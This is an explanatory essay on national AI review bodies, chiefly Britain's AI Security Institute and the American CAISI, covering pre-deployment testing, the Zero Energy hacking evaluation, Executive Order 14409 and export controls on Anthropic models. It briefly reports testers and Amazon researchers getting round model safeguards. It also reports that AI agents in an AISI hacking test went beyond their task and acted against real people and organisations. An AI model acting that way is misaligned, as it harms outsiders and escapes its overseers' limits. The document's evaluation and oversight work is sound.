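# National AI safety review bodies: the case for and against

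## What a national AI review body is, and the argument for having one

A national AI review body is a state body whose main task is to examine artificial intelligence systems for risks to safety or national security. Most are new. Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute in 2023, Japan followed, and a Chinese proposal would create a single AI office. Some bodies can only test models and publish the results, while some proposed ones could stop a company from releasing a model. Older bodies do comparable work for nuclear power, medicines, aircraft, foreign investment and finance, and people often use them as examples when arguing about AI bodies.

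Suppose a company has trained a model that can write software, answer medical questions, give investment advice and find security holes in other people's computers. The medicines regulator could claim authority over the medical answers and the financial regulator over the investment advice, and the security services will want to know about the hacking. But nobody is responsible for assessing the model as a whole, and quite possibly nobody in government has the skills to do it. The state therefore has to decide who should assess it and what they may do if they find something dangerous.

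### The models and the tests

The models at issue are frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, define them as highly capable foundation models that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Developers train a foundation model on broad data and can adapt it to many tasks. The word "could" matters because a regulator has to choose which models to examine before anyone has examined them. Other definitions use relative capability. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, include general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) sets no fixed threshold for computing work.

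A law needs a threshold that companies can check themselves against, so legislators often fall back on the amount of computation used to train a model. Whoever sets that threshold has to keep updating it. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that better algorithms let smaller models catch up with larger ones, and that companies design around thresholds. When the United States banned exports of powerful chips to China, for example, Nvidia built slower ones that fell below the limit.

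An evaluation is structured testing of what a model can do and how it behaves. Anderljung and colleagues distinguish between testing which dangerous things a model can do and testing how reliably it does what its developer and users intend. Pre-deployment review is an examination of a model before release by the state or someone acting for it. The American institute published one in November 2024, on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025), the testers found that the model was better at biology, hacking and software work, and they got past its safeguards with publicly available methods.

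A sector regulator is an existing regulator for one field, such as medicines, finance or aviation, that also handles AI in that field. A state without an AI review body may still review a good deal of AI this way. Guha and colleagues report that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, approved 950 AI devices between 1995 and August 2024. But a sector regulator examines products with a stated use, and a general model has no particular use when its developer releases it.

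### What a review body may do, and the forms it takes

A review body may have up to four tasks:

- testing models;
- setting standards, which means writing down what tests a developer must run and what counts as passing;
- approving or forbidding release;
- investigating incidents once a model is in use, and collecting reports of them.

Approval power is the legal authority to forbid a release until the body has agreed, as with a licence. It is the most contested of the four and probably the rarest. The World Internet Conference report, written largely by researchers in Beijing, assessed 24 countries using public information up to August 2026. About two thirds had relatively stable arrangements for setting and updating standards, which a committee can write. Fewer than 40% had them for adversarial testing and audits, which require specialists and equipment. Around a quarter had them for incident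 reporting, and about a fifth for controlling deployment. The sample is not representative, and the deployment indicator also covers measures milder than a veto, so the share with approval power is likely lower still.

A supervisory authority falls between a body that only advises and one that can veto a release. Anderljung and colleagues describe it as punishing a breach afterwards with fines, publicity or exclusion from the market. A licence, by contrast, is something a developer must hold first. They would keep licences for the highest-risk activities, and thought that licensing the models of 2023 might burden developers more than the danger justified. Guha and colleagues observe that a rule requiring the government to review an audit before release can work as a licence, whatever the law calls it. Whether a body has a veto therefore depends on what happens when it objects to a release.

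Review bodies come in roughly four forms. An expert institute tests and advises. Brookings argued for a permanent one in the United States, with well-paid, nonpartisan technical staff, to which companies would voluntarily submit their models. It cites as precedent the government's testing of facial recognition since 2017, in which developers submit their algorithms for ranking by accuracy. A regulator writes and enforces binding rules, and may hold approval power. A review committee draws its members from several departments, which decide or advise together but keep their own powers. Under a supervised industry body, private organisations examine the models and the state oversees those organisations.

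Guha and colleagues lean towards this last arrangement. They suggest an overseer for private AI auditors, modelled on the board that supervises the auditors of American listed companies. They also suggest rules such as paying auditors from a common pool, so that no auditor depends on the company it audits. They concede that AI auditing is far from having certified, independent professionals.

### The argument for unified leadership

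Unified leadership means that one body, under one head, has authority over AI safety policy and its enforcement. The argument for it has four premises.

1. People who can evaluate a frontier model are scarce, and a single body hires them once.
2. Companies deal with one counterpart.
3. Fewer officials can hold up a decision.
4. One person is answerable for the result.

If these hold, a single body should cost less, act faster and be easier for the public to hold to account than many regulators working side by side.

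The premise about scarce experts has the best support. Schuett and colleagues base their advice on the assumption that regulators have limited expertise and access to information, and they urge governments to build capacity quickly. Guha and colleagues cite American staffing plans that show the duplication. The Justice Department listed one attorney for its work on civil rights and AI and asked for 24 full-time staff, while the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau planned to hire 25 technologists. Each additional agency that does this competes for the same people. However, a shared laboratory that lent its staff to all the regulators would also avoid duplicate hiring, so scarcity is a reason to pool experts but not, by itself, to pool legal powers.

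Dealing with a single review body saves companies repeated paperwork and helps keep sensitive information secret. Evaluators need such information about models, and Anderljung and colleagues advise governments to store little of it and show it to few people. Keeping test results at one agency instead of seven leaves fewer places where they could be stolen.

Requiring several agencies to agree makes hold-ups more likely. Suppose a release needs the agreement of seven agencies, and each has a 90% chance of agreeing by the deadline, independently of the others. The chance that all seven agree in time is 0.9⁷, or about 48%, compared with 90% for a single agency. Real agencies watch each other, so their decisions aren't fully independent, but a single agency would still be more likely to agree in time than all seven.

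The argument from accountability is the hardest to test. If seven agencies share oversight, each can truthfully say after a failure that the model as a whole was not its responsibility, but the head of a single review body cannot. It also matters whom the head answers to. If a minister can dismiss the head at will, the head answers in practice to the minister.

### Counting the links

Giving one body the lead can reduce the amount of consultation between agencies. If *n* agencies must all consult each other, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, because each agency has *n* − 1 partners and each pair includes two agencies. Seven agencies therefore form 7 × 6 / 2 = 21 pairs. If one of the seven takes the lead and the others deal only with it, 6 links remain. If the government instead adds an eighth body and takes no powers from the other seven, the count rises to 8 × 7 / 2 = 28.

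| Arrangement | Bodies | Links |
|---|---|---|
| Seven agencies consult each other | 7 | 21 |
| One of the seven leads | 7 | 6 |
| An eighth body joins and nobody gives up powers | 8 | 28 |
| An eighth body joins and the others deal only with it | 8 | 7 |

A new review body can leave a government with more coordination to do than before. Coordination falls when agencies no longer have a duty to consult each other, and a government can remove that duty by naming one of its existing agencies as the lead.

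The count is crude because it weights all links equally. The figure of 21 is a maximum, since the aviation and medicines regulators may have nothing to discuss about a given model. With a lead agency, a message between two other agencies takes two steps, and the lead agency's staff must handle every message. The count also omits the cost of the reorganisation itself, and past mergers of regulators are better evidence of that.

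### The objections

Critics' most developed objection is that a national body would overlap with sector regulators. Guha and colleagues count at least eight American agencies that already have powers over AI. If all eight had to consult each other, they would form 28 pairs, and a ninth body would raise that to 36. Congress or the president would have to divide authority without duplication, a task Guha and colleagues call grueling, and the new agency would lack deep knowledge of employment, finance or medical devices. They also briefly mention that a new agency that hired well might drain the existing ones. The scarcity of experts, a premise of the case for a national body, would then also count against it.

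Supporters can answer that an AI body should review models while sector regulators oversee their uses. Anderljung and colleagues argue that serious risks can arise while a developer is building and releasing a model, before any hospital or bank uses it, and that a thief can steal a model before its release. No ordinary sector regulator oversees that period. This seems a good answer only for the few models with dangerous abilities, so it supports a narrow body. The division of work is also not always clear. A firm that adapts an approved model for hospitals may change what the model can do, and someone has to decide whether the medical regulator or the AI body checks it again.

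Another worry about unified leadership is that it creates a single point of failure. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) is about international institutions, but its reasoning also applies to national ones. When one institution handles many issues, its failure affects all of them, while a scattered arrangement fails completely only if all its parts fail at once. For example, two reviewers who each independently miss a given flaw one time in five will both miss it one time in twenty-five. The extra officials, who were an obstacle in the argument about hold-ups, are a useful second check if their agencies examine different things and know how to examine them. Much of the disagreement over unified leadership is about whether they do.

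Regulatory capture means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. Cihon and colleagues see a risk of capture whether oversight is centralised or not. A single institution is cheaper to lobby, but many parallel institutions favour rich actors who can send people to all of them. Anderljung and colleagues attribute the risk to regulators knowing less than the industry and so relying on its account. That would favour one well-staffed body, and they also propose safeguards such as waiting periods before officials may take jobs with the companies they regulated. Their co-authors include staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, companies that licensing rules would apply to. Guha and colleagues warn that some industry support for regulation may reflect a wish to set standards that only a few firms can meet.

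Political misuse gets less attention in this literature than it deserves. An official who can forbid a release can also delay a company that the government dislikes or wave through a friend's product, and this is easier for a government when it needs only one compliant head rather than seven. The usual protection is a law that creates the body and fixes its powers, so that an official cannot end or rename it by order. Brookings urged Congress to pass such a law for the American institute when it existed only on a temporary footing. A statute guards well against abolition, but it protects the head from political pressure only if it also limits the grounds for dismissal.

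A review body can also delay releases. Setting up a licensing agency and its standards would take months if not years, according to Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a short companion to the article by Guha and colleagues. Once the agency exists, it must review every case. If it can finish ten reviews a year and receives twelve applications, its backlog grows by two a year, and after five years a new applicant waits a year for its review to begin. Developers also update their models constantly, and the body must decide which updates need a fresh review. One remedy is default clearance, which allows a product to be released if the reviewer misses its deadline. This limits the wait but lets some models out unexamined, so the public, rather than the company, bears the risk of an understaffed reviewer.

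### The academic debate

Proposals for a dedicated agency are older than today's chatbots. Ryan Calo's *The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission* (2014) begins with Toyota drivers whose cars had accelerated without warning. The US road safety agency could not tell whether software was to blame, so it borrowed engineers from NASA, who cleared the software in 2011. Calo's strongest point is that no government can do this every time. Drones, driverless cars and trading programs raise related problems, but each agency deals with them separately and learns little from the others. Calo proposed a body that would advise all of them and, at least at first, make no rules. *Do We Really Need a Federal Robotics Commission?*, a reply in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, cited bureaucratic precedent and doubted that such a body would stay this limited.

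Andrew Tutt's *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017) proposes requiring an agency's approval before certain complex and dangerous algorithms can be sold. Makers would first have to show that an algorithm is safe and effective for its intended use. Tutt's strongest argument is that criminal law and lawsuits are poor tools for preventing harm if makers cannot foresee failures or explain them afterwards. When IBM's Watson answered "Toronto" to a question about US cities on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, for example, its own engineers could only guess why. The proposal's main weakness is its reliance on "intended use", which suits a drug or a driving system far better than a general model.

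Cihon and colleagues gave the most useful reply to the objection that AI covers too many different things for one institution. Energy and the environment have no neat borders either, yet most states run ministries for both. Cihon and colleagues think that whether to centralise depends on the institution's design, and that locking in a bad structure may be worse than leaving governance scattered. They mention expiry dates in the founding law and scheduled renegotiation among the ways to keep a structure open to repair.

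Guha and colleagues argue that regulation can have its own "alignment problem", missing its target much as an AI system may pursue something other than what people want. Their strongest point is that anyone founding a new body should first ask whether the harm is specific to AI. They cite a study in which chatbots helped students plan how to obtain a pandemic virus. Wikipedia offered similar pointers, and they suggest that checks on the laboratories that make genetic material might prevent more harm than rules for chatbots. The comparison used 2023 chatbots and is out of date, and the World Internet Conference report of November 2026 lists criminal misuse among the AI risks already doing real damage, but the question still applies. To learn about new risks, Guha and colleagues would start with mandatory and voluntary incident reporting, which needs little new administration.

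Among these writers, only Tutt comes close to defending fully unified leadership, with expertise, standards and approval power in one body. Calo wanted a body with the expertise but not the power. Citing this literature in support of "a single AI agency" is therefore unclear unless the citation specifies which kind.

### Four questions for every body

The objections apply strongly to some designs and barely to others. Four questions reveal most of the difference, and they can be asked of a nuclear regulator as well as an AI institute.

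The body's powers include the four tasks, but they also depend on whether a company can decline to take part and on what happens when the testers find a danger.

A national AI review body's accountability depends not only on its formal reporting line but also on who appoints its head, who can dismiss that person, and whether the body was established by statute or only by order.

The average review time leaves out a lot, because companies plan around the slowest cases, and because a time limit that the reviewer can pause differs from a deadline after which clearance is automatic.

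A review body's budget and headcount are usually public. Companies' spending on compliance usually is not, and it falls hardest on small firms. Fees from the companies under review can keep the body's laboratory running when the legislature cuts its budget, but they also give the body a reason to keep those companies content.

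## The United Kingdom: an expert institute that tests models but cannot stop them

The British government funds the AI Security Institute (AISI) in London, so the institute does not depend on money from the companies whose models it tests. However, no law obliges developers to show it their models, so it can examine an unreleased model only if the company agrees. AISI is the best-funded body of its kind, which makes it a good case for seeing how much a state can achieve with expertise but no legal powers.

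### From taskforce to institute

In 2023 Rishi Sunak's government assembled a small group of technical specialists, soon known as the Frontier AI Taskforce, so that ministers would not have to rely on companies to explain the most capable models. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November, when Sunak hosted an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the founding paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, gave the institute the jobs of testing advanced systems, doing safety research and sharing what it learned, and stated that it was not a regulator.

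In February 2025 ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to the parliamentary record on Parallel Parliament (2025), the minister said that the new name better matched what the team had always worked on, such as AI's use in chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, and that questions of bias and free speech belonged elsewhere. The change needed no legislation because the institute has no statutory basis. A minister could also close it without legislation.

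### Money, staff and accountability

The government gave the institute £240 million in 2025, and its annual budget is about £66 million, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. In October 2026 ministers promised another £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The American evaluator gets about $10 million a year.

The institute has roughly 100 staff, drawn from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a 2026 New York Times report published in The Indian Express. Its budget works out at about £660,000 a person, far above civil service pay, so much of the money presumably goes on computing, contractors and research grants.

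The institute hired quickly at the start. By February 2024, three months after its founding, it had recruited leaders from Google DeepMind and Oxford and taken on 23 new researchers, according to AISI's own progress reports. By May the technical team had passed 30 and the institute had announced an office in San Francisco. It pays less than private firms, but *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) argues that it has still brought top technical people into government. Xander Davies, for example, who leads the team that attacks models' safeguards, chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco. The chance to work on unreleased models is probably part of the attraction. If so, losing access to them would hurt hiring as well as testing.

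The director, Henry de Zoete, works under ministers, and Parliament has less control over the institute. In September 2026 the Business and Trade Committee (2026), a group of MPs, complained to de Zoete that the institute had taken almost two months to answer a request for a meeting and had then offered a date in a recess, when members would be away. The committee can summon and criticise, but it cannot direct the institute's work.

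### One evaluation, from access to aftermath

On 1 December 2026 the institute published the result of its hardest hacking test to date, run on two OpenAI models, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with the British institute and its American counterpart as voluntary. The institute does not test every model. De Zoete told MPs that it examines those that represent "industry-wide capability jumps", and that it had tested GPT-6 Astra before release, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. For Zero Energy, the institute tested both models with their safeguards against hacking disabled. If a model runs on its developer's own computers, disabling those safeguards requires the developer's help, so a useful evaluation depends on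 that help as well as permission.

To test models, the institute spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. SpecterOps, an American security firm, helped to build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, helped to review its security design. Unlike an earlier, easier simulated network, Zero Energy had no deliberately planted route in. The institute told each model to take administrative control of the research part of the network but gave no advice on how to do it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, the institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed.

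Both Astra models succeeded in every run they completed. The run counts below come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, and the times and costs come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
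| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (older) | none | – | – |

An unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra.

The institute listed the conditions that made the task easier than a real attack. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users, and had automated protection but no security staff watching it. One of Windows's own defences was off for technical reasons, and the systems lacked recent patches. The most serious limit was a setup error that gave the models more initial access to internal systems than intended, though they still had no login details. The test is therefore good evidence of what these models can do inside a network, but weak evidence that they could get in. The easy start doesn't explain the whole result, since the older model failed.

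The institute treats these results as a minimum, because it did not test the models with a human working alongside them and thinks that better tools or bigger budgets could improve their performance. But Peter Haigh of the NCSC warned against reading the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

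After a test, the institute shares its findings with the company, works with the security agencies to interpret them, and publishes some of its research. In this case it published a summary and a technical report, and the NCSC advised organisations to take steps such as fixing weaknesses within hours instead of days. Because the British state has no power over the developer, it usually responds to a bad result by telling possible victims to prepare.

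The company has no legal duty to act, but in practice companies often do. Davies told the New York Times that developers try to fix the problems the institute's team finds and then report back. There is some evidence that this process helps. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* summarises the institute's first two years of testing. Between one generation of models and the next, the time testers needed to find a general way round a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours. The companies' own safety teams surely deserve some of the credit, and every system tested could still be bypassed.

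That arrangement works for faults, because a company usually wants to repair them. The Zero Energy result was different because the ability to break into a hardened network isn't a fault in the model. The remedy is to decide who may use it and with what safeguards. OpenAI made that decision, and public versions of the models were already available when the institute's report came out.

Testing can also do harm. In August 2026 the institute disclosed that AI agents in one of its own hacking tests had gone well beyond their task and acted against real people and organisations. The test covered seven models and 122 runs, and the agents had internet access so they would have the tools a real attacker has. The institute paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened internet controls and began monitoring runs as they happened. By 1 October it could resume most of its testing, according to AISI's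 *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It ran Zero Energy with the internet off.

### Sector regulators and the bill that never came

Since 2023, British policy has left AI mainly to sector regulators, which apply a common set of principles under their existing powers. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* finds merit in this because the rules can adapt to each field, but notes that many regulators lack the money, powers and technical skill for the job, and that frontier models may need a more centralised approach. AISI supplies some of the missing skill, but when it finds a dangerous ability in a general-purpose model, there is usually no regulator to hand the finding to.

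The Labour government that took office in 2024 drafted a bill to close part of that gap. According to media reports cited by the Tony Blair Institute, it would have made the companies' voluntary safety commitments legally binding and turned AISI into an arm's-length body, with more distance from ministers. By September 2026 there was still no bill, and the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, had not revived the plan, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, had introduced a private member's bill to ban the development of superintelligent AI, but such bills rarely become law without government backing.

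The government has instead added to what exists. In October 2026 it said it would consider using a cyber security bill to get serious AI incidents and near misses reported (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, objected that the plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers (Woollacott, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, 2026). The Budget that month set aside £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate incidents in which AI agents go rogue (Professional Security, *Budget comments*). Burnham then announced a cabinet committee on AI, chaired by the prime minister (10 Downing Street, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). The committee may settle disputes between departments. Nobody has yet said whether the new unit, the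 NCSC or AISI, whose staff know the models best, will lead when an agent causes damage.

### Should the tester also enforce?

In June 2023, around the time the taskforce was set up, the Tony Blair Institute suggested a national laboratory, Sentinel, that would research and test advanced AI and serve as the "brain" of a British regulator and eventually an international one. The reasoning was that nobody yet knew how to control such systems, so whoever wrote the rules would need researchers close at hand.

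MPs returned to the idea in November 2026, when the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee (formerly the Business and Trade Committee) published *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The report praised AISI but listed ten gaps around it, including the lack of any power to obtain a model, require incident reports or stop a release. Its central point is that voluntary cooperation works while a company and the institute agree about a model, but guarantees nothing when they disagree.

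The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill and a new statutory regulator separate from AISI. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the regulator could demand independent checks of a company's safety claims, pause risky training, forbid a release or suspend a service. Ministers would decide how much risk is acceptable and AISI would supply the technical evidence.

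Jonathan Reynolds, the Business Secretary, has rejected a legal duty to submit AI models for testing. He argues that with one, Britain could lose access to the most advanced models, which come from the United States, followed by China. He said that having rules and "no one to regulate" would be as bad as having all the companies and no rules, according to Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*. The interviewer asked about this because the head of MI6, the foreign intelligence service, had just suggested that developers must allow independent testing.

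There are further reasons to keep testing and enforcement separate. A company that fears a ban is likely to hand over only what the law requires, but the institute also needs things that are hard to define in a statute, such as a version of the model without safeguards and engineers willing to answer questions. Enforcement powers could also make the institute less credible, because a body that must defend a ban in court has reason to play down weaknesses in its tests. AISI could publish its setup error without legal risk. Finally, researchers who joined to study models may not want to become inspectors.

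These points are not equally strong. The one about access weakened in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. Anthropic had already withheld Claude Mythos 5.1. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that access returned after 17 days, but the institute's lack of regulatory powers had not prevented the interruption. In 2024, Computer Weekly had also noted reports that some developers had not given the institute the early access they had promised. A British law might not have done better, because the two American companies would have had to choose between a British legal order and a request from their own government, and they would probably have followed the request.

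The committee's separate regulator meets the objections about credibility and hiring, but not fully the one about candour. If AISI must pass its findings to a body that can forbid a release, a company has the same reason to be guarded as if AISI held that power itself. If AISI may keep its findings confidential, the regulator has to find evidence elsewhere. The regulator could order tests from outside evaluators, using methods AISI has developed, while AISI's own work with companies stays voluntary. That would cost more and would need evaluators who are good enough. Testing and enforcement also need not conflict, since Britain's nuclear regulator both assesses reactor designs and licenses sites. The argument for keeping AISI out of enforcement seems sound for as long as access is voluntary, but it is a much weaker argument for having no enforcer at all.

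### A fast start, and nobody waiting

The British case is good evidence that a government can build technical capacity quickly. The institute began pre-deployment testing within about three months of its founding. In April 2026 it published findings on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview six days after the company announced the model. It needed no statute or court ruling to do this. The bill, by contrast, has still not appeared more than two years after Labour took office.

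AISI is this fast partly because it has no power to enforce. No company has to wait for it, so it can choose which models to test, publish late or stop work without delaying a product. When it paused its riskiest tests after the August incident, no release had to wait for them to resume. If AISI had approval power, the same pause would have blocked every model that needed one of those tests or, under default clearance, let those models be released unexamined.

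## The United States: voluntary review by an office without a law behind it

The American evaluator, like the British institute, tests a model only if the developer agrees, and its budget is about an eighth of the institute's. But most of the leading developers are American companies, so the US government has a way to stop releases that the British government doesn't have. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law against Anthropic, and the company switched off its two strongest models for nearly three weeks.

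### One office, three names

The Biden administration set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. According to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, the institute's first leaders included Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, as head of AI safety.

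The Trump administration kept the office but changed its purpose. On 3 June 2025 the Commerce Department replaced the institute with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) (ASME, *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*, 2025). A NIST presentation (2025) described CAISI as industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing and joint research. In March 2026 another NIST presentation (2026) listed five focus areas for the office: spreading AI through the American economy, helping American AI to sell abroad, tracking the competition with China, secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries.

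On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered the executive branch to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence". NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a web page on the agency's AI work, had the new wording by the next day. That autumn CAISI also got its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Officials could rename the office by announcement both times because it has no statutory basis.

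The office's access to models rests on voluntary agreements. Hatheway (2026) reports in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that in May 2026 the office added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to its existing partners, OpenAI and Anthropic. Hatheway thinks the testing may well be rigorous but objects that an office that presents itself as industry's contact point isn't an independent evaluator. The office concentrates on national security risks such as hacking and biological weapons, so its work mostly leaves out other public concerns such as privacy.

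### Ten million dollars and no permanent director

CAISSI receives $10 million a year, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November, and that has to cover both its specialists and the computing that tests require. Anthropic has promised the government a significant amount of computing for testing and research. The offer is useful, but a company under review would be supplying some of the reviewer's equipment.

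In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, to direct the office, and then gave the job to Chris Fall. The Associated Press describes this as hiring and firing a director within days, but *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that the department changed its mind while Burns was still going through the hiring formalities. Fall had been an Energy Department official in Trump's first term, according to MeriTalk. He resigned in July after three months.

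A Commerce official told reporters that Fall's appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a successor within weeks, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In November the office still had no permanent head, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, was running it in addition to NIST.

By August it had also stopped publishing its evaluations, and members of Congress had begun to ask why. Publishing findings is the main way a body with no powers can put pressure on a developer. Without published evaluations, outsiders can't tell whether the testers found nothing, found a problem and persuaded the company to fix it, or found a problem that the company ignored.

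The Associated Press also reported, citing two anonymous former officials, that CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not respond to specific questions about CAISI.

Critics fear that political staff could soften or suppress findings, even on matters as serious as biological weapons, to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, argued for leaving such work to nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. Others think an office closer to the president would have more prominence and perhaps more money.

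The hopeful reading has some support in the office's recent history. Its independence was not strong before, since the Commerce Department could replace a director who had barely started, and distance from the White House did not bring it money, a stable director or much influence. But an informal arrangement is a poor way to get those benefits, because it doesn't commit anyone to a budget and leaves no clear record of who asked for a finding to be changed. The office has also stopped publishing, which adds to the critics' worry.

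### Executive Order 14409

The main American rules on pre-deployment review are in *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It deals mostly with cyber defence, but Section 3 covers frontier models.

That section puts three departments in charge: the Treasury, the Department of War acting through the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and code-breaking, and Homeland Security acting through its cyber defence agency, CISA. They must consult the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser, both in the White House, and the Commerce Department through NIST. The text doesn't name CAISI, the government's specialist AI evaluator, so CAISI has a role only as part of NIST.

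The departments had 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a review with these steps:

1. The agencies build a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests of how well a model can hack.
2. They set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a given model qualifies, after consulting the other offices.
3. A developer may ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies.
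4. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that organisations such as operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences first.

A draft in May had allowed 90 days. The 30 days come before the model's release to the partners, and the order does not limit how long the partners may then have exclusive access. The public may therefore wait longer than 30 days.

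The section does not require developers to take part. Its last clause says that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Agencies therefore cannot cite the section as a source of approval power. The clause does not ban licensing under other laws, however, and the order elsewhere explicitly preserves the powers agencies hold under them.

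A secret benchmark is hard for developers to train towards and reveals less to hostile states about what worries the NSA. But a developer cannot work out alone whether its model counts, whereas it could with a published compute threshold. The test is also narrow, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges models by it, with no outsider in a position to catch mistakes. It proposes adding assessors from federally funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which don't depend on developers' money, while cleared agencies keep the final decision. It also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. An additional assessor would need time, which would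 come out of the agencies' own testing if the 30-day period stayed fixed. Publishing the criteria would take much less time, and it would let a company that the government had left out see why.

The framework still appears to be unpublished. *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) reported that the agencies were close to a final version in late July, but that it was still unclear how the review would work, what counted as a frontier model and whether taking part was really voluntary. CBS News reported in September that the government had finished the framework in August without making it public. In October the Federation of American Scientists was still objecting that there was no public definition of a covered model and no criteria for partners.

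### How Washington stopped two models

Ten days after signing the order, the administration used a different law to restrict two models that Anthropic had already released. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Fable was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected organisations for defensive security work. In the table, the account of 11 and 12 June comes from Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and the other dates come from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

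| Date (Eastern Time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 11 June, evening | Amazon tells officials that its researchers have got round Fable's safeguards |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives an export control letter |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access |
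| 26 June | The Commerce Department lets selected American organisations use Mythos |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access |

The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including those inside the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, although the letter did not order a shutdown.

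#### The legal power

American law requires a licence to send certain technologies abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers these controls, and it can privately tell a company, in an "is informed" letter, that a particular export now needs a licence. The department has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security.

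Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal grounds given in Lutnick's letter. The first was a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second was a rule against exports that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

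Lawyers doubted that either ground went far enough. The military intelligence rule concerns named countries, but the letter covered every foreign national. Using a model over the internet may also not count as an export. The bureau had treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014. Congress was considering a bill to bring remote access under those controls, which suggests that the bureau did not already have that power.

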